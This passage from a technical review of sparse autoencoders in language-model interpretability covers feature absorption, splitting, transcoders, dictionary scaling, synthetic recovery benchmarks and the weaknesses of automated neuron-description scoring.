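The encoder can compute the strengths for the merged dictionary. The first latent takes the dot product of x with a − b, which gives 1 for the activation a and 0 for a + b. The second takes the dot product of x with b and multiplies it by √2, which gives 0 for a and √2 for a + b. The first latent still has the direction of "starts with S", but it is inactive on "short", and the latent for "short" has absorbed the "starts with S" component.

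Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named the problem and demonstrated it with four perpendicular features in a 50-dimensional space and an SAE with four latents. The first feature was present in 25% of activations and the other three in 5% each. When the features occurred independently, the SAE found all four perfectly. When the second feature occurred only alongside the first, the SAE learned a latent for the first that switched off whenever the second was present, and the latent for the second pointed along the sum of the two. By the arithmetic above, this merger reduces the pair's average L1 from 0.30 to about 0.27 at these frequencies.

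Independent features are safer from merging because b sometimes occurs without a. Each time it does, the merged latent would reconstruct b as a + b, adding 1 to the squared error. This protection fails if the SAE has a spare latent, because it could then keep a and b separate and add the merged direction for when both occur. Toy models have learned such combinations, but McDougall and colleagues list it as an open question whether SAEs do the same in language models.

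TopK and JumpReLU correct shrinkage, but training still favors absorption because the merged dictionary uses one active latent where the true one uses two. A TopK SAE can use the freed latent for another feature, which reduces its error.

Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model. One latent in an SAE for its fourth layer appears to detect words that start with S, but it is inactive on "short", which has its own latent. The "short" latent's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the direction that a probe found for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main latent's similarity. However, it activates about five times as strongly as the main latent typically does, so it contributes a similar amount of first-letter information. Switching off the "short" latent sharply reduced the model's preference for the right letter, but it had little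 effect when the researchers first removed the part of the latent's direction that matched the probe.

"A is for Absorption" found absorption in all of the several hundred SAEs it tested, and changing their size or sparsity did not fix it. A researcher who reads the strongest examples for the main latent will conclude that it detects words starting with S. This is true for most of those words, but the examples don't show the ones it misses. Such gaps would be a serious weakness in a latent used to monitor a model for deception.

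### Feature splitting and Matryoshka SAEs

Larger dictionaries also tend to divide broad features into narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. A small SAE may have one latent for mathematics where a larger one has separate latents for algebra and geometry. Chanin and colleagues found an SAE with one latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with an uppercase "L". Splitting occurs because SAEs are trained to keep few latents active. If mathematics always appears with a more specific topic, a latent for each topic can represent both with one active latent instead of two.

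Splitting does less harm than absorption because the pieces remain easy to recognise, and a user can combine them. But it means the features an SAE finds depend partly on how many latents its developers chose, so no single dictionary is a definitive list of a network's features.

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues introduced Matryoshka SAEs in 2025 to preserve the broad features. Each SAE contains nested dictionaries of increasing size. For instance, it might have to reconstruct the activation using only the first 1,000 latents, then the first 4,000, then all 16,000. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors at every size.

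The example with a and b shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the smallest dictionary has one latent, with direction a. If the latent switches off whenever b is present, this dictionary reconstructs a + b as zero, for a squared error of 2. If it stays on, only b is missing and the error is 1. Training therefore favors keeping the latent for a active whenever a is present, and a later latent can supply b.

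This only partly solves the problem, because the single direction that best fits both activations lies between a and a + b. With the frequencies from Chanin and colleagues' experiment and no offsets, it is about 13 degrees from a. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page, Matryoshka training helps the newer SAEs detect more useful concepts, but McDougall and colleagues list its effect on splitting as an open question.

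### Transcoders

An SAE trained on the output of an MLP layer can show what the layer produced, but not how the layer produced it. A transcoder learns to imitate the computation. It receives the layer's input x and tries to predict the layer's output:

ŷ = W_dec σ(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec

loss = ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² + a sparsity penalty

The equations are almost the same as an SAE's, but the target is different. Each latent now activates when the input meets a certain condition and adds a direction to the output, so it can replace a step of the layer's computation.

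Transcoders make it easier to follow a computation from one layer to the next, because with the original MLP layers the path would run through many neurons at once. Suppose a latent in an early layer has strength 3 and adds the direction (0.6, 0.8) to the residual stream. A latent in a later layer reads the stream with encoder weights (1, 0.5). The first latent's direct contribution to the second is 3 × (0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 3. This calculation is valid if the researcher holds the attention patterns fixed.

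Some of what an MLP layer does is close to linear, and a basic transcoder has to use latents to reproduce it. A skip transcoder adds a linear term, W_skip x, to handle that part, so the latents only have to reproduce the rest. McDougall and colleagues found that adding this term made the transcoder's output match the original layer's more closely.

Training a separate SAE on each layer can also produce several copies of the same feature. If the model detects French in layer 5 and keeps this information in the residual stream, the SAEs for layers 6, 7 and 8 may each learn a latent for French. A crosscoder is an SAE that reconstructs the activations of several layers from one shared set of latents. A cross-layer transcoder also shares latents across layers, but it approximates the computation of the MLP layers. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP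 outputs at that layer and later ones.

When McDougall and colleagues traced how Gemma 3 1B produced its next token on a test prompt, the cross-layer transcoder accounted for the same share of the influence with fewer latents than separate transcoders. But it takes more compute to train because its decoder connects every pair of layers, and they trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models.

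A transcoder's circuit describes the transcoder, and the original layer it replaces may produce the same output through different steps. Experiments by He and colleagues, in which networks solved a task equally well with different numbers of units, are a reason for caution about assuming that the steps match.

### From one layer to very large models

The first well-known SAEs were trained on tiny models. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. Their dictionaries had between 512 and 131,072 latents, and they studied one with 4,096 in detail. Training on more data made the latents easier to interpret.

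The next year, Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its commercial models, and OpenAI applied it to GPT-4. The largest dictionaries that developers have described for a model date from this period. Later open releases have narrower dictionaries but cover many more places in each model:

| Year | Language model | Latents in the widest dictionary | Layers covered |
|---|---|---|---|
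| 2023 | One-layer transformer (Anthropic) | 131,072 | Its only MLP layer |
| 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 34 million | One, near the middle |
| 2024 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 16 million | One, five-sixths of the way through |
| 2025 | Gemma 3, five sizes up to 27 billion parameters (Google DeepMind) | About 1 million | All, with the widest dictionaries at four |
| 2026 | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, up to 35 billion parameters (Alibaba) | About 128,000 | All |

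Gemma Scope 2 has SAEs for three places in every layer: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. Each place has two dictionary sizes and two levels of sparsity, for a total of 12 SAEs per layer, not counting transcoders, the wider dictionaries and the versions for chat models. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, has TopK SAEs for the residual stream only. It has 544 in total, two for every layer of seven models.

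SAEs also exist for much larger open models. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* presents two for DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and its *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes one for Kimi K2 Thinking, which has about a trillion. Goodfire collected 3 billion activations from a single layer of Kimi K2 Thinking for what it calls an initial pass. Bricken and colleagues used more than twice as many for their one-layer model, and OpenAI used 40 billion tokens for GPT-4, so the size of a language model is a poor guide to how thoroughly an SAE covers it.

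Some latents in a dictionary may be dead, meaning that they are inactive on every input, so the total number of latents can overstate how many are in use. A dead latent has no effect on the output, so the usual training signal cannot reactivate it. Gao and colleagues report that only 12 million of the 34 million latents in Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude were alive. In their own tests, up to 90% of latents died without measures to prevent it.

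To reduce the number of dead latents, Bricken and colleagues periodically reset them to match activations that the SAE was reconstructing poorly. Gao and colleagues initialized the encoder weights as a copy of the decoder directions and added a second loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones miss. With these changes, only 7% of the latents in their 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4 were dead. *Qwen-Scope* uses the same extra loss and reports that almost all of its SAEs have at most a negligible number of dead latents.

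The number of dead latents depends on how "dead" is defined. Gao and colleagues call a latent dead if it has not been active in the last 10 million tokens, so a working latent for a sufficiently rare concept could be counted as dead.

### What the dictionary leaves out

No SAE in use rebuilds activations perfectly. Gao and colleagues measured how the error for GPT-4 changed as they spent more computing power, and fitted this curve:

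error = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084)

C is the computing power used for the SAE, as a fraction of what OpenAI used to train GPT-4. An error of 1 means the SAE does no better than always guessing the average activation. Halving the second term takes almost 4,000 times as much computing power. The first term is constant, so on this curve 9% of the variation would remain unexplained however large the SAE became. This is an extrapolation, but the curve fitted the data much better with this constant term than without it.

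How much the missing part seems to matter depends on the comparison. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with reconstructions from their 16-million-latent SAE, the predictions became about as bad as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same SAE scores 98.2% on a more common scale, where zero is the performance of the model with all activations at that layer set to zero. Zeroing the activations does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction gets a high score.

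Some of what an SAE fails to reconstruct may be noise that no dictionary could describe. The rest includes features that the SAE has no latent for, since wider SAEs find some features that narrower ones miss completely. Gao and colleagues found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error.

Eliminating reconstruction error would not be enough to make a dictionary useful. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct every activation with one active latent, by having a direction for each possible activation. Its reconstruction and sparsity would be perfect, but we would learn nothing from it about how the activations are organised.

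### Curved features

SAEs also assume that each feature is a straight line along which only its strength varies, but many concepts do not seem to have this form. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that the language model Llama 3.1 8B represents the days of the week as a loop, and temperatures, years and colours as curves or curved surfaces. Mathematicians call such shapes manifolds. When they gradually moved an activation from the centre of the "Wednesday" examples to the centre of the "Thursday" ones, the model's output probabilities also changed smoothly, which suggests that the model uses the shape.

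An SAE can still rebuild a curve by combining straight lines. For example, it might represent the days of the week in any of three ways. In what Bhalla and colleagues call compact capture, the same few latents are active for every day, and their strengths together give the day's position on the curve. In shattering, each day has its own latent. In dilution, many latents overlap. One might cover Monday to Wednesday, another the weekend and a third only Friday.

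To see when SAEs capture a shape compactly, shatter it or dilute it, they built artificial activations from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips, and trained TopK SAEs on them. Compact capture was best when about four latents were active at once. SAEs with fewer active latents shattered the shapes, and those with more diluted them.

For *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, Goodfire trained five types of SAE on Llama: the original L1 design, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. They kept only the SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variation in the activations. On average, these needed far more latents to describe a shape than it has dimensions, which is a sign of dilution. For calendar years, most SAEs learned some latents for the final digit, each active for one year in every ten, and others for the decade. For temperature, a latent at one end of the curve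 was labelled "Cold weather and its effects", and one at the other end was labelled as extreme heat. Both labels are reasonable, but neither reveals that the model has a temperature scale.

Bhalla and colleagues tried to recover the shapes by grouping latents. Comparing the latents' directions did not work, because two latents can describe neighbouring parts of a curve and still point in quite different directions. They had more success with a statistical model of which latents tend to be active together and which tend to exclude one another. It recovered the groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and found an unexpected one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. The researchers regard this as a workaround until methods can look for curved shapes directly.

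They also argue that curved features explain several known problems with SAEs. Two training runs may produce different dictionaries because there are many equally good ways to divide a curve into pieces, and adding a single latent's direction to an activation may push it off the curve. On this view, the main mistake is interpreting latents one at a time. But curvature cannot be the whole explanation, because the features in Chanin and colleagues' experiment were straight and the SAE still learned the wrong ones.

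## Do sparse autoencoders recover features that are known in advance?

The four-feature experiment by Chanin and colleagues showed that an SAE can learn a wrong dictionary even from clean data, but it was too small to show how common the problem is. Larger tests use hundreds or thousands of artificial features and require a score for how closely the learned dictionary matches the true one.

The usual score takes each true feature in turn and finds the latent with the most similar direction. If f is the true direction and d₁, d₂, … are the latents' directions, then:

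recovery(f) = the largest value of (f · dⱼ) / (‖f‖ ‖dⱼ‖) over all latents j

A feature's recovery score is the cosine similarity between its direction and that of the nearest latent. The score is 1 if the two directions are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. Researchers usually count a feature as recovered if its score exceeds a threshold such as 0.8, 0.9 or 0.95. Scores well below these thresholds are weak evidence of recovery, because the nearest of many latents will be fairly similar to any feature by chance. With 3,200 random latents in 100 dimensions, the nearest one has a cosine similarity of about 0.34 on average.

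An SAE can reconstruct activations well without recovering the features. Suppose the true direction is (1, 0), but the SAE has latents with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8). Adding them with strengths of 5/6 each gives exactly (1, 0), yet the feature's recovery score is only 0.6. Sparsity should discourage this, since the wrong dictionary uses two active latents instead of one. Experiments with artificial data can test whether it does.

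### Tests on artificial data

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) built activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. About 20 features were active at a time, with strengths mostly close to 1. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the true number of features and their sparsity. Nobody knows these two values for a real model.

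In the first version of the test, each feature was active on 0.625% of activations. The BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on the number of active latents for each activation leaves less room for alternative solutions.

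In the second version, the most common features were active on about one activation in 16 and the rarest on about one in 300,000. This is closer to the long tail of rare latents that researchers see in SAEs for language models. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. This fits the training objective, because missing a rare feature adds little to the average error.

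The data contain no noise, so the true dictionary with the true strengths would explain all of the variance. Explaining 67% should therefore already have been a warning. But for a real model nobody knows how much variance can be explained, and Korznikov and colleagues say researchers would usually consider 67% reasonably strong.

The test is also hard because an SAE's encoder works in a single pass, so active features interfere with the readings of other features. If k features of similar strength are active in n dimensions, and their directions are random, the typical interference is about √(k/n) of a feature's strength. With 20 active features in 100 dimensions, as here, that is √(20/100) ≈ 0.45. Even an encoder that used the true directions would give about 40 of the inactive features a higher reading than a typical active feature. TopK's result shows that an SAE can still learn the directions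 under these conditions, but the other designs might not fail on data with less interference.

The number of active latents can matter as much as the SAE's design. In Bal's toy model, which stores 22 features in eight dimensions, a TopK SAE with four active latents recovered all 22 features in each of three runs, at a threshold of 0.9. With 13 active latents, it recovered only 11% of them on average, but its reconstruction error was about 34 times smaller, so choosing between the two SAEs by reconstruction error would have favored the one that recovered fewer features.

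In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) set a stricter standard. An SAE succeeds only if each of the 256 features, which lie in 64 dimensions, has its own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. The experiment is part of a published research agenda and was planned for 165 settings, which vary the strength of the L1 penalty, the number of latents, and the share of features that come in pairs where one occurs only alongside the other. Plascencia trained 20 SAEs in each of ten settings, and none of the 200 recovered all the features. In the best setting, an average of 3.6% of the features met the similarity threshold.

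The other 155 settings remain untested under the original protocol. Plascencia tested all 165 with a faster, more common training method, and none of those 3,300 SAEs succeeded either. However, 1,100 of them could not have succeeded because they had only 128 latents for 256 features. No SAE in either experiment merged paired features the way theory predicts for the ideal solution to a simpler two-feature problem. Most latents pointed somewhere between the true directions and random ones.

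These SAEs reconstructed their activations almost perfectly but were hardly sparse. They had between about 75 and 123 active latents on average, while the data had at most eight active features on average. That many latents can reconstruct almost any activation in a 64-dimensional space. The penalty was too weak to make the SAEs sparse, which a practitioner would have noticed by checking L0. Plascencia tested only the original L1 design, with penalties up to 0.01. On Bal's easier problem, the same design recovered 15% of the features with a penalty of 0.003 and 77% with a penalty of 0.1. It is unclear whether a stronger penalty would have helped here, since the latents in Plascencia's grid were further from the true features at 0.01 than at 0.003.

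### Correlated features and hierarchies

Independent features are unrealistic, as absorption shows. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger artificial dataset with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. They arranged 10,880 of the features in trees, like "golden retriever" under "dog" under "animal". A feature in a tree can be active only if its parent is, and features with the same parent are never active together. Other features tend to occur together, and some are much more common than others.

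They gave each SAE only 4,096 latents, because they expect any SAE for a language model to have fewer latents than the model has features. One of their scores pairs each latent with a different true feature, so that no latent counts as a match for several features, and averages the cosine similarities of the pairs. Another treats each latent as a detector for its closest feature and computes its F1 score. F1 combines the share of the latent's activations that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences that it detects, and equals 1 for a perfect detector.

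Matryoshka SAEs did best on both scores, with an F1 of about 0.88, even though their reconstructions were poor. Simple classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The other SAEs, too, missed fewer occurrences but raised more false alarms when more latents were active.

The F1 of 0.88 and the recovery rate of 7–9% measure different things. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso average over latents, so the roughly 12,000 features without a latent don't lower the F1. Korznikov and colleagues report the share of features recovered, which falls with every missing feature. By the formula above, the interference in SynthSAEBench is also lower, at √(34/768) ≈ 0.21.

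Details of training and measurement also seem to matter. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their own SAEs on SynthSAEBench, TopK ranked first and Matryoshka last. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's earlier comparison, which did not include TopK, Matryoshka SAEs beat the two other designs that both papers tested. So it is too early to say which design recovers features best.

SynthSAEBench also revealed a problem with more powerful encoders. A Matching Pursuit SAE finds the latent that best fits the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the process on what is left. These SAEs had the best reconstructions but did poorly on both feature scores. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions, so that the features overlapped more, the Matching Pursuit SAEs' reconstructions improved while their feature scores fell. The other SAEs' reconstructions got worse.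 The Matching Pursuit SAEs had learned to exploit accidental overlaps between features. This result strengthens Bricken and colleagues' case for a simple encoder.

### Standard scores and partly random dictionaries

For a real language model, researchers cannot compute recovery, so they rely on indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues tested four of these scores by giving them dictionaries that could not have learned properly. They trained SAEs on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B in the normal way, then trained three restricted versions:

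- In the first, the decoder's directions stay fixed at random values, and only the encoder learns.
- In the second, each decoder direction can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- In the third, the encoder's weights stay random, which largely fixes when each latent is active.

The table shows the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents. Probing measures how accurately the single best latent detects a concept such as a profession or a language, where guessing would score 0.5. Editing copies some latents' values from one input to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". An edit scores well if it changes the model's answer for Paris's country to Japan but leaves its answer for the language as French.

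| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder fixed at random directions | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Decoder kept near random directions | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Encoder fixed at random weights | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The fourth score tests automatic descriptions. One language model describes a latent, and another uses the description to predict which texts activate that latent. The predictions were right 90% of the time for the fully trained SAE and 88% for the one whose decoder was kept near random directions.

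Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that their restricted versions "match" trained SAEs. They take the best restricted version for each score, and no single version comes close on all of them. In their own statistical tests, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Each version had only three training runs, so a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two versions are equal.

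The version that did best is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of up to 0.6 to some other direction that the SAE learns. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a direction can still learn a lot within this limit. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity to the starting point from 0.8 to 0.95, which lowers the 0.6 to about 0.31, the explained variance fell to 0.691, but the probing and editing scores fell only to 0.637 and 0.681.

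Even so, the gaps are small for dictionaries with such severe restrictions. A good probing score may partly reflect the dictionary's size, since a few of 73,728 latents will correlate with almost any concept. A high score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's features. The trained SAEs may still have found them, and Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the scores, not of SAEs. Their argument about TopK is weaker. Because restricted TopK SAEs also scored well on Gemma, they suggest that TopK's success on artificial data was specific to that setup. That inference relies on the same scores, which can't show that TopK's advantage disappeared if they can't identify a good dictionary.

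*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026) checked the scores against known answers, using the artificial features of SynthSAEBench. Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five designs and added three deliberately damaged ones, two with random weights and one with its decoder directions shuffled. The comparison also included an oracle whose latents had exactly the directions of 4,096 true features and were active exactly when those features were. A good score should rank the oracle first and the other SAEs by how close they come to it.

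A score called Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) failed this test. SCR measures how much of a classifier's bias disappears when the latents most associated with an unwanted attribute are switched off. The classifier is first trained on biased data, for instance data in which every doctor is male. With ten latents switched off, which is the standard setting, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than the oracle. With 500 switched off, better dictionaries tended to get lower scores (rank correlation −0.64). One possible reason is that the oracle needs only one latent for the unwanted attribute, so most of the latents switched off represent something else.

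At its standard setting, a related score, Targeted Probe Perturbation, had almost no correlation with how similar the latents were to the true features. When the test switched off 500 latents, both scores also fell as an SAE was trained on a real model, which would imply that the SAE gets worse as it learns.

Sparse probing did better. Its rank correlation with the same measure was 0.48 to 0.87 on tasks involving features the SAE could be expected to cover. But it can't distinguish good dictionaries from perfect ones. When the probe could use 16 latents, almost every trained SAE detected single features with more than 99% accuracy, although the average similarity between latents and true features was only 0.56 to 0.79.

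Chanin could not check the scores for editing and automatic descriptions in this way, because they need real language and the artificial features have no meaning in words. Those two scores differed least between trained and partly random SAEs in Korznikov and colleagues' tests, so they most need an independent check.

### Partly known answers in trained networks

In 2024, several groups tested SAEs on trained networks with some known features, as a compromise between artificial data and language models whose features nobody knows. These experiments are now mainly of historical interest because they used early SAE designs and mostly small networks, but few later tests have combined a trained network with known features.

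Karvonen, Wright and colleagues used transformers trained to continue lists of moves in chess and Othello. The networks' input contains only moves, but they need to keep track of the board to predict legal ones. The researchers worked out the board from the moves, which gave them labels for thousands of positions, such as "there is a knight on F3". They looked for an SAE latent that is active exactly when such a statement is true. The SAEs did much better on the trained networks than on networks with random weights, but not as well as linear probes trained with the labels.

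A test like this depends on testing for features that the network uses. Earlier work found that an Othello network represents each square as "mine" or "theirs", from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of as black or white. A search for latents that mean "black" would have counted the SAE as a failure even if it had recovered the network's features correctly.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda built a reference dictionary for the indirect object identification task. They knew which facts about a prompt matter, such as the two names and their order. For each value of these facts, they averaged the activations of all prompts that share it and subtracted the overall average. This gives a direction for "the indirect object is Mary", for example, which researchers can use to change the model's answer. The SAEs found interpretable features for the task, but these were worse than the reference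 directions for controlling the model. Sometimes a slightly stronger feature hid a weaker one that mattered, and sometimes the SAE split a simple two-way distinction across many latents.

In the third case, SAEs may have corrected the manual results. The curve detectors identified by hand in InceptionV1 left gaps between the orientations they covered. Gorton trained SAEs on the network's early layers and found latents for some of the missing orientations, which no single neuron detects clearly. This supports the view that InceptionV1 has features that are not visible in individual neurons, though Cammarata now disputes that view.

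However, the extra curve detectors are not conclusive evidence. Orientation varies continuously, and Bhalla and colleagues have shown that SAEs tend to divide such features into pieces. An SAE could therefore produce a latent for an intermediate orientation even if the network represents that orientation only by combining the detectors on either side.

### Controls that need no known answers

Other checks can reveal problems even when nobody knows the true features. One is to train SAEs on a random network instead of a trained one. Heap, Lawson and colleagues did this with transformers in 2025, and automatic descriptions of the resulting latents scored about as well as descriptions of latents from trained transformers.

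This is probably because a random network still passes on information about the text it receives. A latent for a particular word can be easy to describe even though the network has learned nothing about that word. An easily described latent may therefore reflect the structure of the text more than anything the network does. The board-game experiments, which used labels for something the network had to compute, did show a large difference between trained and random networks.

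Another check is whether repeated training produces the same features. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same data with different random seeds and found that only about 30% of the features were shared. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) reviews later work that makes this less worrying, because the unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction or prediction and cluster in small subspaces that reappear from run to run. SAEs trained with different seeds may therefore identify the same important part of the activation space but divide it into different features.

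Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount of training data instead of the seed. They compared SAEs trained on up to 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both matched those of the same reference latent, with cosine similarities above 0.7. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the shared portion rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. For the original L1 design, it rose from 28% to 47%. Reconstruction quality was already close to the reference with far less data, so it was a poor indicator of whether the latents had stabilized.

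These percentages may even be too high. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples, the latent has the same index number in both SAEs. With thousands of latents, this would be very unlikely unless the two SAEs began training from the same random directions. Korznikov and colleagues found that directions can stay close to their starting points well into training, so part of the agreement could come from shared starting directions.

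Comparing runs can't prove whether a latent is true or false. Two limited dictionaries could contain different parts of a longer list of real features, so a latent found in only one run may still be true. Absorption follows from the training objective, so the same error may appear in every run.

A statistical method called knockoffs can limit false discoveries among latents that seem related to a label. The researcher creates a fake copy of each latent that has the same statistical relationships with the other latents but no direct connection to the label. The researcher then rejects any latent that predicts the label no better than its copy, and uses the number of copies that predict the label better than their originals to estimate how many false discoveries remain.

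In 2025, Enkhbayar applied this method to 512 latents from a small language model, with positive or negative sentiment as the label. At a target of 10% false discoveries, about a quarter of the latents passed. The false discovery rate is guaranteed only if the model of how the latents vary together is accurate. Passing also shows only that a latent carries extra information about the label, so the latent could still be a mixture of several features or have no effect on the language model's output.

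To test whether latents that match a true feature have an effect, Bal presented each matched feature alone and switched off its latent. A match meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.9. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 matched latents were never active when their feature was present, so switching them off did nothing. In an SAE with too many active latents, the same was true of 3 of 18 matched latents. Some of these inactive latents had similarities above 0.999.

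In the well-trained SAE, the cause was two pairs of features with almost exactly opposite directions. The SAE had one latent for each pair, and because a latent's strength can't be negative, each latent was active for only one feature in its pair. Bal's score ignores the sign of the similarity, so it counted both features as recovered. The formula used by Korznikov and colleagues keeps the sign and would have rejected the false matches. A researcher could still steer the model towards the other feature by pushing the latent in the negative direction, but could not use the latent to detect that feature.

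Bal then tested a published SAE for GPT-2 Small. Of 83 hand-chosen concepts, seven had a latent that passed the similarity threshold, and one of those latents was never active for its concept. The problem can therefore occur in a real model, but the sample is too small to estimate how often.

### Real features in imperfect dictionaries

Defenders of SAEs can reply that an incomplete dictionary is still useful if many of its latents are real features, because researchers can learn from those and ignore the rest. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso add that SAEs performed imperfectly even on data that fully satisfied the assumptions behind SAEs, so the fault lies in their design and training, which researchers can improve.

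SynthSAEBench supports this reply, since an F1 of 0.88 means that typical latents in the best SAEs are good, though not excellent, detectors of true features. The test with features of varying frequency is also compatible with the reply, because the SAEs recovered many of the common features. Absorption and disagreement between seeds show that some latents are unreliable, but others could still be real. The partly random SAEs show that researchers need better scores, which is a separate question from whether the latents are real.

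The reply fails for the test in which all features were equally common, at least for the three designs that failed that test. The BatchTopK dictionary recovered only 3 of 3,200 features, so it contained almost nothing worth keeping. Defenders of SAEs would have to argue that real features are not equally common and probably interfere less with one another. Plascencia's SAEs also contained few true features, but they were so far from sparse that they provide little evidence about SAEs with a sensible L0.

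Korznikov and colleagues tested whether latents carry meaning in groups, even if single ones do not, by letting the probe use the five best latents instead of one. The trained SAEs beat the best partly random version by between 2.6 and 7.1 percentage points, so using groups did not clearly distinguish them from partly random SAEs either. Relying on groups would also lose the main attraction of SAEs, which is that people can label, monitor and adjust one latent at a time.

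Even if many latents correspond to real features, a user still has to know which ones do. For a common concept, labelled examples and interventions can determine this. It is much harder to determine for rare features, which have few examples and which the SAEs in the variable-frequency test were most likely to miss.

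## Writing and scoring descriptions of features automatically

Researchers who have a dictionary of latents, or just a list of neurons, still have to find out what each unit means. They usually have a language model write a short description of each unit, then use a language model to test the description. Both steps can go wrong, and errors in the test are harder to notice.

### OpenAI's method and its first results

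Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this approach in their 2023 work on GPT-2 XL. It has three steps:

1. Show GPT-4 the texts on which a neuron is most active, with the activation at each token, and have it write a description.
2. Give GPT-4 only the description and some texts, and have it predict the neuron's activation at each token. This step is called simulation.
3. Compare the predictions with the real activations.

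The score is the correlation between the two over all tokens in the test texts:

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²)

Here a is the real activation at a token, p is the predicted one, and ā and p̄ are their averages. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and 0 means they are unrelated.

Most descriptions scored poorly. Only 5,203 of the 307,200 neurons (1.7%) had a description that captured more than half of the variance, equivalent to a correlation above about 0.71. OpenAI reported more than 1,000 neurons with scores of at least 0.8, but found most of them uninteresting. These results reflect what GPT-4 could do in 2023, and researchers studied the same neurons again in 2026.

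OpenAI also pointed out that the descriptions covered only the text that activates a neuron, not the neuron's effect on the model. A neuron that activates on full stops might make the model capitalize the next word, or it might track the number of sentences.

### How a wrong description can score well

Suppose a neuron responds to the working week and its deadlines, and its strongest activations are on "Monday", "Friday" and "Tuesday". A language model shown only those three tokens writes the description "days of the week".

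| Tokens | Real activations | Predictions from "days of the week" |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, Friday, Tuesday | 10, 9, 8 | 10, 10, 10 |
| river, blue, said | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| deadline, invoice, overdue | 3, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Saturday, table, green | 0, 0, 0 | 10, 0, 0 |

On the first two rows, which contain top examples and random tokens, the description scores 0.99. On the last two, which contain weak activations and a day that does not activate the neuron, it scores −0.43. On all twelve tokens it still scores 0.75, because the large activations dominate the sums. If the score depended only on predicting whether the neuron is active, the description would be right for three of the six active tokens and five of the six inactive ones.

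OpenAI's scores could fail to show that a description was too broad. Each score came from five texts with top activations and five random ones, as Huang, Geiger and colleagues explain in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one text in a thousand contains "2001", there is only a 0.5% chance that any of the five random texts will contain it and reveal the mistake.

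Huang and colleagues tested 300 neurons with GPT-4 scores of at least 0.8 on new sentences. On average, a neuron was active on 64% of the phrases that fitted its description, and only 50% of the phrases that activated it fitted the description. One neuron with the description "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" and to a sentence about Philadelphia, but not to "Thursday". Among these 300 neurons, higher GPT-4 scores were not associated with better results on the new test (correlation −0.1). When Huang and colleagues intervened on the neurons, they found no evidence that the neurons played a causal role in how the model handled the concepts in their descriptions.

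### Detection, fuzzing and other tests

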